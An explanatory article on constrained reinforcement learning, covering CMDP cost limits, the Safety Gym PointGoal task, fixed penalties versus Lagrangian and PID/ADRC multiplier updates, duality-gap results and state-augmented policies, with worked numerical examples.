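# Constrained reinforcement learning: how cost limits are enforced, measured and guaranteed in learned policies

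## What is constrained reinforcement learning, and how is a cost limit written down?

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately measured cost under a limit that a person has chosen. The reward measures how well the agent does the task, such as how quickly a car reaches its destination, and the cost measures what should stay rare, such as coming too close to another vehicle. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports that this constrained formulation has become the prevalent one in the wider field of safe reinforcement learning.

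### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state s of its environment and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward r. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights θ.

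The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many algorithms use the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy π with the largest expected return, written J_r(π).

PointGoal, a small simulated robot task, illustrates these terms. It comes from Safety Gym, a suite that OpenAI released in 2019 with *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a library in which a Peking University group rebuilt and extended the suite. The robot, Point, moves on a flat plane, with one control to drive it forwards or backwards and another to turn it. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, the plane at level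 1 holds a goal area, eight circular hazards and one vase. Hitting the vase incurs no cost at this level.

The robot receives only 48 readings from a simulated lidar, 16 each for the goal, the hazards and the vase, and 12 numbers from its own motion sensors. On every step the reward is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, so driving away from it earns a negative reward. Reaching the goal earns a bonus, and the goal then moves to a new place. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and starts with a new random layout, which prevents the policy from memorising a single route.

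### How a policy improves

The value V(s) of a state is the discounted return that the policy earns on average from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the same average when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The difference is the advantage:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose Point is in a state with value 8. If driving straight on leads to an average return of 8.5 and turning away leads to 7.6, the two actions have advantages of +0.5 and −0.4.

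A policy-gradient method uses advantages to decide which way to shift the network's weights. Apart from a discount weighting that implementations usually drop, the gradient of the expected return is

∇J_r(π) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) · A(sₜ,aₜ) ]

where the expectation runs over episodes that the policy itself generates. A step along this gradient makes actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less so. The method needs no model of the robot or the plane, only sampled episodes. Its weakness is that the samples describe the current policy. After a large change to the weights the old advantages no longer apply, and performance can collapse.

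Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits the size of each change. In the configuration that Ji and colleagues used, PPO first runs the current policy for 20,000 steps, or 20 full PointGoal episodes. A second network, the critic, predicts state values, and the algorithm combines these predictions with the observed rewards to estimate the advantage of every action taken. It then makes up to 40 rounds of gradient updates on the objective

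E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A ) ]

where ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. An action with positive advantage that had probability 0.10 therefore gains nothing from rising past 0.12, and the objective offers no reason to push it further. After the updates PPO discards the data and collects a new batch.

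This procedure does not account for the hazards. When Ji and colleagues evaluated ordinary PPO on PointGoal, the agent averaged a return of 26.32 and spent 48.20 steps per episode inside hazards, because the quickest route to a goal often passes through them.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard way to add safety to a Markov decision process is to make it a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A CMDP keeps the states, actions and reward, and adds one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₘ with limits d₁, …, dₘ. Each cost has its own expected return, J_cᵢ(π), defined like the reward return but with cᵢ in place of r. Costs also have values and advantages, so an algorithm can estimate how much an action will add to future cost, as it does for reward.

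A policy is feasible if it satisfies every limit. The feasible set is

Π_C = { π : J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m }

and the aim is to find the policy in Π_C with the largest J_r(π). The definition presupposes that the set is not empty, in other words that some policy can meet all the limits together.

In PointGoal, the only cost is 1 for each step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise, and the limit is d = 25. The simulator returns this cost separately from the reward, so the sample program in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* keeps a running total of each for every episode. Safety-Gymnasium's object descriptions also include a formula in which the cost grows with the robot's depth inside the circular hazard, but the default setting in Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* makes every cost 1 or 0. If an experimenter switches that setting off, a limit of 25 no longer refers to a number of steps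 spent in a hazard.

Discounting also changes what a cost limit allows. Textbook definitions of a CMDP usually discount the cost, while Ray and colleagues apply the limit of 25 to the undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 on every step has a discounted sum of only about 100. A discounted limit of 25 would therefore allow a robot to spend a quarter of its time in hazards, ten times the share the undiscounted limit allows.

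Ray and colleagues also argue that a limit suits safety requirements because safety measures generally have a saturation point, beyond which a further reduction makes a system no safer in any useful sense. The limit marks that point, so the CMDP does not reward a policy for reducing cost below it. If two policies average 24 and 0 unsafe steps, both are feasible, and the one with the higher return is preferred. A designer could instead subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but would then have to guess before training which multiple produces the intended level of safety.

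### From operations research to neural networks

Researchers credit the formalism to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman showed that problems with finitely many states and actions have an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise. Randomising can help even when there is only one limit. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a short route, with reward 20 and cost 50, and a detour, with reward 10 and cost 0, and its expected cost may not exceed 25. A deterministic policy has to take the detour and earns 10. A policy that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected cost of 25, which meets the limit, and earns 15 on average.

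Small CMDPs with known transition probabilities also have an exact solution by linear programming, which Kushwaha and colleagues set out. The unknowns are numbers x(s,a), the expected discounted count of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Both returns are weighted sums of these counts:

J_r = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) and J_c = Σ x(s,a) c(s,a)

The objective and the limits are therefore linear in x. One further constraint, also linear, requires visits to each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into that state. A standard linear programming solver finds the best x, and dividing x(s,a) by the sum of x over all actions in state s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in s.

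This approach cannot be used for PointGoal, because its observations are 60 continuous numbers, so nobody can list the states, and the learner does not know the transition probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning keeps Altman's problem statement but gives up the exact solution. It represents the policy with a neural network and estimates both returns from sampled episodes. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published an influential method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), in 2017. Ji and colleagues describe it as the first general-purpose policy search method guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at each iteration. Two years later, the Safety Gym paper proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of avoiding harm while an agent is still learning.

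Someone still has to supply the costs and limits. A simulator can report every step an agent spends in a hazard, but Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that cost functions and budgets are often unknown or hard to specify in practice, because a designer would have to anticipate every unsafe behaviour to write them down.

### What a limit of 25 permits

An expected cost limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows the robot to be in a hazard 2.5% of the time on average. Unconstrained PPO has a cost of 48.20, almost twice the limit, so a policy must behave differently to meet it.

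The limit applies only to the average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Nine episodes without any violation and a tenth with 250 unsafe steps average 25. A policy that spent one episode in forty entirely inside hazards and avoided them in all the others would also be feasible. The coin-tossing agent above is designed this way, with half its episodes costing 50, twice the limit. Because PointGoal draws a new layout for each episode, the average also runs over easy and hard layouts, and a feasible policy may regularly exceed 25 where hazards crowd the path to the goal.

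The total also doesn't reflect how the unsafe steps are spread over an episode. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) illustrates this with a task in which agents approach the centre of a circle and incur a cost of 1 for each step in a forbidden zone. Two trajectories accumulate similar total costs, but one contains much longer unbroken runs of unsafe steps. For a robot that overheats in a hot area, twenty-five separate one-step crossings and one stay of twenty-five steps could have very different outcomes, yet both count as the same cost in the CMDP. Researchers have written stricter limits, on the probability of a costly episode or on the cost in each state, for cases where a limit on the average is too weak.

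### Three demands on a safe learner

The phrase "satisfies the constraint" can refer to three different achievements, and an algorithm may manage one without the others.

**The final policy is feasible.** Under this definition, only the policy at the end of training has to meet the cost limit, which suits an agent that learns in simulation and is deployed afterwards. In the 2023 PointGoal evaluation by Ji and colleagues, where the limit was 25, TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost as it learns, ended with a return of 18.99 and a cost of 22.87. CPO ended with a higher return, 20.52, but a cost of 27.44. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, so by their rule TRPO-Lagrangian is better despite its lower return. However, feasibility depends on the true expected cost, and these costs are averages over a limited number of evaluation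 runs, so a difference of two or three unsafe steps from the limit is weak evidence.

**Every policy during training is feasible.** This matters when the agent learns on a physical machine, where early mistakes do damage even if later policies are careful. Ray and colleagues track such damage with the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. In PointGoal, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode met the limit, but not necessarily that every policy did. A run that alternates between policies costing 0 and 50 per episode has a cost rate of exactly 0.025, even though half of its policies are infeasible. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that an acceptable cost rate can hide large swings of this kind.

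**No unsafe event occurs at all.** Kushwaha and colleagues write this as a limit on the cost of every step, which must hold with probability one. One of their examples is the torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the maximum even once can cause irreversible damage. This requirement is much stricter than keeping every policy within an average cost limit throughout training. Ray and colleagues trained their Point agents for 10 million steps. If every policy along the way had averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode, the robot would have spent 250,000 steps in hazards without any policy breaking the limit.

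If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, a designer can require a fixed policy to have no violations in an ordinary CMDP by setting d = 0, since the average cost is zero only if violations have probability zero. Learning such a policy safely is harder, because an agent that discovers hazards by running into them violates the constraint while it learns. To avoid this, it needs some knowledge of the hazards before its first step, or a separate component that intercepts dangerous actions.

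## Why not simply subtract a penalty from the reward?

### The case for a fixed penalty

The simplest way to discourage a cost is to subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The designer chooses a coefficient λ, at least zero, and trains the agent on

r_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ c(s,a)

Subtracting a penalty turns the task back into an ordinary Markov decision process, so PPO or any other reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it unchanged. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for strict requirements, but they also explain why penalties are popular in deep learning. Training keeps a single objective, needs no additional variables and takes about as much computation per step as it would without the penalty. They also consider a penalty the better model for a soft preference. If a robot should save energy but nobody can name a maximum,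 a penalty on energy use describes the aim better than a limit would.

A designer who wants a PointGoal agent to take at most 25 unsafe steps per episode can set that number directly as a cost limit. With a penalty, the designer has to find the penalty weight λ that produces this number.

### Why the right coefficient is hard to find

Ray and colleagues object that no formula converts a safety requirement into a penalty coefficient before training. In PointGoal, the coefficient λ sets how much progress towards the goal offsets one step in a hazard. The number of unsafe steps that results from a given λ depends on the layouts, the robot's steering and the learning algorithm, so the designer has to train a policy to find out. If λ is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

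*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both failures in one task, Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle. The researchers trained policies with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and subtracted a fixed penalty with a coefficient of 1, 5 or 50. The penalised cost also included a learned estimate of the probability of entering the unsafe region soon. With a coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward and accumulated very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it minimised the cost and never learned to earn any reward. The paper's own algorithm, CPO, calculates a new coefficient at every update. It kept the cost close to the limit and still earned reward.

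The robot may have failed at a penalty of 5 because staying put really is the best behaviour at that setting, or because the penalty discouraged it from moving before it had learned to run. The test does not show which explanation is correct. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) mapped return against cost for different values of λ on eight safety tasks and also found that the results depend strongly on the value chosen.

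Trial and error takes a lot of computation because each trial is a full training run. In one example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, a systematic search needs seven runs to find an acceptable coefficient for training a neural network with half of its weights removed. They also trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. When the coefficient instead adjusted itself during training, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid reached 70%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed value. Both examples are supervised learning tasks, where training is usually more stable than in reinforcement learning, so the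 ease of tuning may not carry over.

Even if a fixed coefficient leads to a safe final policy, it doesn't ensure that earlier policies stay within the limit, as Ray and colleagues point out. The coefficient needed to stay within the limit can also change as the agent improves. An ant that can barely walk has little to gain from leaving the safe region, so a small penalty is enough to keep it inside. In one of Achiam and colleagues' runs with an adjustable penalty, the robot approximately satisfied the constraint until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. The penalty then rose too slowly to prevent a spike in cost.

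### A one-state example

In some problems, no penalty coefficient works. Consider an agent with a single state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 at cost 0, the risky action gives a reward of 3 at cost 1, and the average cost per step may not exceed 0.25. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward is 1 + 2p and its average cost is p. The best feasible policy therefore has p = 0.25 and an average reward of 1.5 per step.

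With a penalty λ, the risky action is worth 3 − λ and the safe action is worth 1. If λ is below 2, the agent always chooses the risky action and incurs four times the permitted cost. If λ is above 2, it always chooses the safe action, so it earns only 1 and leaves its whole cost allowance unused. At λ = 2, both actions are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer p = 0.25 to any other value of p.

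Subtracting a penalty can fail when the best policy under the cost limit has to randomise, like an agent that tosses a coin to choose between a short route and a detour. But the penalised problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

### The Lagrangian and the dual function

The Lagrangian of a constrained problem makes the role of λ precise. For one limit d it is

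L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. A problem with several limits has one multiplier for each. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed λ the policy that maximises L is also the best policy for the penalised reward.

The dual function is the largest value that the Lagrangian can reach at a given λ:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ d, so for any λ ≥ 0 its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. Therefore g(λ) is an upper bound on the return of the best feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the return of the best feasible policy.

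In the one-state example, L = 1 + 2p − λ(p − 0.25). Below λ = 2 the maximum is at p = 1, and above it the maximum is at p = 0, so

g(λ) = 3 − 0.75λ for λ ≤ 2, and g(λ) = 1 + 0.25λ for λ ≥ 2

| λ | Value of the risky action, 3 − λ | Best choice | Average cost | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | always risky | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | always risky | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1 | any p | 0 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | always safe | 0 | 1.75 |
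| 4 | −1 | always safe | 0 | 2 |

The dual function has its minimum of 1.5 at λ = 2. The best feasible policy also earns 1.5, so the duality gap is zero. The optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is raised. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would increase the best reward by 2 × 0.01, from 1.50 to 1.52.

### Occupancy measures and the zero duality gap

One expects a zero gap from a convex problem, where averaging two solutions never gives a result worse than the average of their results. Reinforcement learning problems do not have this property when the unknown is the policy. Suppose an agent in a two-room corridor can go forward or stop in each room, and earns a reward of 1 if it goes forward in both. One policy always goes forward and earns 1, and another always stops and earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that goes forward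 half the time in each room and earns 0.25 on average, which is less than 0.5, the average of the two returns.

The difficulty disappears when the unknown is the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Occupancy measures are the counts x(s,a) from Altman's linear program, divided by their total. The average of the two corridor policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a policy that tosses a coin in the first room to decide whether to enter the second, and always goes forward once there. This policy earns 0.5, the average of the two returns.

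In general, any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, and both the return and the cost return are linear in ρ. A CMDP is therefore a linear program in ρ, even though it is not convex in π. In the one-state example, we maximise ρ(safe) + 3ρ(risky), where the two shares add up to 1 and ρ(risky) ≤ 0.25. The solution is ρ(safe) = 0.75 and ρ(risky) = 0.25, which are also the probabilities with which the best policy chooses each action.

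Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used this structure in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove that the gap is also zero for continuous states and actions. Let P(d) be the best return under the limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy whose return is the average of the two returns and whose cost is at most the average of the two limits. The best return at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so P is concave. A straight line can then touch the graph of P from above at the actual limit, and the line's slope is the optimal multiplier. In the one-state example, P(d) = 1 + 2d for limits up to 1, so the slope is 2.

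Most constrained problems in deep learning have no such guarantee. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.25, the best feasible value of cos x is about 0.97, but the best bound from the dual function is only 0.75. Choosing x = π/2 a quarter of the time and x = 0 otherwise would meet the limit on average and give an average cos x of 0.75, but the original problem allows only one x. A reinforcement learning policy can randomise, which closes the gap between the best feasible value and the dual bound.

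### Slater's condition

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, together with Slater's condition: some policy must satisfy every limit with room to spare. In the one-state example the policy that always plays safe has cost 0, well below 0.25. Such a policy also shows how large the optimal multiplier can be. If its return is J_r and its cost return is J_c, then

λ* ≤ (P(d) − J_r) / (d − J_c)

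In the example the bound is (1.5 − 1) / 0.25 = 2, which happens to be the exact value.

If no policy has a cost strictly below the limit, the multiplier λ may have to be infinite. Suppose an agent chooses a number a between 0 and 1. Its reward is √a, its cost is a, and the cost limit is 0. The only feasible choice is a = 0, but for any finite λ of at least ½, the penalised agent chooses a = 1/(4λ²). Raising λ brings a closer to 0, but a never reaches 0 for any finite λ. A limit of zero on a cost that cannot be negative never satisfies Slater's condition, so the theorem does not cover the strictest requirement, which is no violations at all.

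### What neural networks lose

The proof lets the agent use any policy, while a trained agent can use only those that its network can represent. Paternain and colleagues therefore proved a second, weaker result. Suppose that for every policy there are network weights whose action probabilities differ from it by at most ε in total in each state. The value of the dual problem for the network then falls short of the true optimum by at most

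(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁ B) · ε / (1 − γ)

where B₀ bounds the size of the reward, B bounds the constrained signals, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tighter version of the problem. At γ = 0.99 the division by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100, because small differences in each action alter which states the agent visits later. A tight constraint, with a large multiplier, makes the bound weaker still.

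Paternain and colleagues admit that commonly used networks do not meet the assumption. For continuous actions, most networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a bell-shaped distribution. They cannot represent a policy that steers hard left half the time and hard right the other half, which may be necessary to mix a fast route with a safe one. The one-state example avoids this problem because its network can assign any probabilities to the two discrete actions.

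The result also assumes that the learner can find a nearly optimal policy for each λ. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved for each λ with an exact shortest-path algorithm, the gap vanished. It shrank more slowly when they replaced the exact solution with a single policy-gradient step. When they forced the policy to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn the task.

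A further limit appears in *robust* reinforcement learning, where a policy has to satisfy its constraints under every transition model in some set because the true model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is positive. The worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the cost, in which case one occupancy measure no longer describes both. The gap in the example is zero without the uncertainty.

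### Why the best multiplier may not give a feasible policy

Even if a designer finds λ*, an ordinary agent trained on the penalised reward may not learn the best feasible policy. In the one-state example, every policy is optimal for the penalised reward at λ* = 2, so a learning algorithm may return any of them, including the one that always takes the risky action.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of this problem. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may not solve the constrained problem. Zero gap guarantees that the two problems have the same optimal value, but not that they have the same solutions.

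Their example is a monitoring task with three regions. From region 0 the agent moves to region 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or go back to region 0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible in region 0. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin in every region to choose its next move. The two multipliers reward time spent in regions 1 and 2. If both are below 1, the agent returns to region 0 as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that multiplier's region forever. The correct policy is optimal only when both multipliers equal 1, and in that case every other policy is optimal too.

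Exact ties of this kind occur whenever the best feasible policy has to randomise. The penalised problem always has a deterministic solution, so at λ* at least one deterministic policy is optimal alongside the randomised one.

### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by letting the multiplier λ keep changing after training, rather than looking for a single value. The policy takes the current multiplier as an additional input, and is written π(a|s, λ).

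During training, the algorithm draws many values of the multiplier λ and trains the policy on the corresponding penalised rewards. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can do this, and the limit isn't used at this stage. During execution, the network's weights stay fixed and λ starts at zero. After the agent has acted for a set number of steps, a simple rule raises λ if the cost exceeded the limit and lowers it if the cost was below the limit. A separate family of algorithms applies such a rule during training instead.

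In the one-state example, suppose that λ changes after every step by 0.5 times the difference between the cost and 0.25. A risky action raises λ by 0.375 and a safe one lowers it by 0.125, though never below zero, so λ tracks how far the agent's accumulated cost has exceeded 0.25 per step. If λ starts at 0, the agent takes six risky actions, which bring λ to 2.25. It then repeats a cycle of three safe actions and one risky one. Its average cost tends to 0.25 and its average reward to 1.5, although the policy at any moment is either always risky or always safe.

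Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that this works whenever Slater's condition holds, the signals are bounded and the measured averages are unbiased. The long-run average of each constrained signal then meets its limit with probability one. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size of the multiplier and B bounds the difference between the constrained signal and its limit at any step. In a larger monitoring task with four regions, they ran a trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements.

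The guarantee covers only the average cost over an unlimited time, so it allows bursts of cost like the six risky actions at the start. It also requires the agent to keep measuring its costs after deployment. One could instead save every policy that appears while λ changes and pick one at random, but this means storing many networks.

The policy also has to respond sensibly to whatever multipliers arise in use. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026), which applies the idea to mobile networks, notes that the original method does not prescribe how to sample multipliers during training. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to many agents and proves that violations vanish as, among other things, the multiplier's step size shrinks. Its experiments keep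 the step size fixed, so some error remains in the multiplier.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on unfamiliar tasks in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They left a trained network unchanged and made actions less likely in proportion to a multiplier and the predicted immediate cost, updating the multiplier after each episode. This adaptive multiplier had a lower average cost than fixed multipliers in four of five environments. In the fifth, a simulated ant with a hidden speed limit, both cost and return were higher. Compared with no multiplier, it reduced the share of ant episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Kwon and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee staying within budget, partly because the network predicts only the cost of the next step.

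## How do Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training?

Lagrangian methods learn the policy and the penalty on cost together. After each batch of episodes, they raise the Lagrange multiplier λ if the average cost was above the limit and lower it if the average was below. They are primal-dual methods because they update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) in turn. The standard example is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues tested in the 2019 Safety Gym paper.

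### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps, 20,000 in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, and the program records a reward and a cost for each step. The average cost per episode is the estimate of J_c.
2. One critic predicts future reward and a second critic predicts future cost. From these predictions and the recorded data, the algorithm estimates a reward advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c for every action.
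3. PPO updates the policy with its usual clipped objective, but uses the combined advantage A_r − λA_c, the form given in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026). Some implementations also divide by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not produce very large policy updates.
4. The algorithm sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose driving straight ahead has a reward advantage of 0.5 and, because the route passes through a hazard, a cost advantage of 0.4. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is 0.1, so the update makes driving straight ahead more likely. At λ = 1.5, the combined advantage falls to −0.1, so the update makes that action less likely.

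The fourth step is gradient descent on the Lagrangian with respect to λ. With Spoor and colleagues' step size of 0.035, λ rises by 0.81 per round when a PointGoal policy has a cost of 48.2 and the limit is 25. If the cost later falls to 20, λ drops by 0.175 per round.

### Why cost and penalty oscillate

In the one-state example, the best feasible policy takes the risky action a quarter of the time, which just meets the cost limit of 0.25. Suppose η = 0.9 and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ in each round. That policy always takes the risky action when λ is below 2 and always takes the safe action when λ is above 2.

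| Round | λ | Policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | always risky | 1 | +0.675 |
| 2 | 2.475 | always safe | 0 | −0.225 |
| 3 | 2.25 | always safe | 0 | −0.225 |
| 4 | 2.025 | always safe | 0 | −0.225 |
| 5 | 1.8 | always risky | 1 | +0.675 |

Over each cycle of four rounds, the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 1.5, which is the optimum. But no single policy in the cycle is optimal. If training stops after round 1, the policy has four times the permitted cost, and if it stops after any of the next three rounds, the policy earns a reward of only 1. With a smaller step size of η = 0.09, λ stays between 1.98 and 2.05, but the cost still jumps between 0 and 1.

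A neural network changes more gradually than this agent, and its delay causes a second kind of oscillation. Let p be the probability of the risky action. Suppose that p rises at the rate 2 − λ, and that λ rises at the rate α(p − 0.25). Combining the two gives

p̈ = −α(p − 0.25)

where the dots stand for the second derivative with respect to time. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so p swings around 0.25 forever. The multiplier reaches its peak just as p has fallen back to 0.25. The penalty is therefore strongest when the cost is already back at the limit, and it pushes p further down.

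*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found this quarter-cycle delay in a real training run. A simulated robot, Doggo, had to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, and both its cost and its multiplier oscillated throughout training. The paper also showed, building on Platt and Barr (1988), that the friction in such a system comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions. The one-state example has no friction because both functions are straight lines.

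Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that training may therefore pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### PID control

The ordinary update makes λ proportional to the sum of all past violations, apart from its starting value and the floor at zero. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues added two more terms from the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers that are common in industry:

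λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D)

Here e is the latest violation, J_c − d, and I is the running total of violations, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. D is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The user chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D.

The proportional term K_P e becomes negative as soon as the cost falls below the limit, even if the running total is still large from earlier violations. It adds friction, −βṗ, to the spring equation, so the swings die out. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, possibly before it reaches the limit. PID control helps only because a network changes in small steps. The agent in the table always picks one action or the other, so no rule for λ could make it choose p = 0.25.

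In the Doggo task, PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. Stooke and colleagues then combined PID control with PPO and reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time. Later tests have been less consistent. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) found that the PID version earned less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal, but about 50% more on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner has to obey a speed limit.

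### A moving target for the cost

Early in training a policy may cost several times the limit, so a controller that aims directly for the limit makes a large correction and often overshoots. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace the fixed limit with a target r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to d. If the cost is initially steady, the target is

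r(t) = d + (J_c(0) − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed. With k = 0.1, a starting cost of 75 and a limit of 25, the target has fallen to about 45 at t = 20.

The method takes its name from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique that estimates everything the controller cannot model as a single disturbance and compensates for it. Here the disturbance includes noise in the cost estimates and the effect of the changing policy. After substitution, the rule for the multiplier becomes

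λ = (a + ωb)(J_c − r) + (b + ω)(J̇_c − ṙ) + ωa ∫(J_c − r)dt − r̈

where a and b are gains and ω sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts. The first three terms are again proportional, derivative and integral control. If r is fixed at d, the rule reduces to PID control with a particular choice of gains. The practical differences are therefore the moving target and a procedure that sets ω from recent changes in cost.

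Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with four learning algorithms on two tasks and measured the violation rate, the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit. With PPO on RacecarGoal, where a simulated racing car drives to goals, the violation rate was 80.9% for the ordinary update, 72.3% for PID and 47.1% for ADRC. With TRPO, the rates were 64.3%, 49.3% and 34.0%. ADRC helped little with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored data, where the rates were 75.3%, 73.3% and 71.2%. On the second task, CarPush, ADRC reduced TD3's violation rate to 40.6%, compared with 70.5% under PID.

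The paper's headline figure of up to 74% fewer violations matches a single gain setting on RacecarGoal, a = 0.01, where the violation rate was 20.4% for PPO with ADRC and 79.3% with PID. At a = 1, the ADRC rate was 70.0%, so the method still needs some tuning. In the ablation on the same task, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33.1% to 65.4%, and removing the procedure for ω raised it to 54.1%.

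### Penalising the excess directly

An augmented Lagrangian leaves the update of λ unchanged and adds a squared penalty to the policy's objective:

J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (κ/2)[J_c − d]₊²

Here [x]₊ means max(x, 0), so the extra term is active only while the policy exceeds the limit, and κ sets its strength. The term changes the policy gradient in the same way as raising the multiplier from λ to λ + κ[J_c − d]₊. The penalty therefore increases immediately when the policy violates the limit, even before λ has grown.

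The squared term also changes the one-state example. With κ = 8 and λ = 1.8, the best policy takes the risky action with probability p = 0.275, whereas without the term it always took that action. The multiplier then rises by only 0.0225, and in later rounds λ approaches 2 and p approaches 0.25. This works because the squared term depends on the policy's average cost rather than on the cost of individual steps, so the penalised problem is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimal policy.

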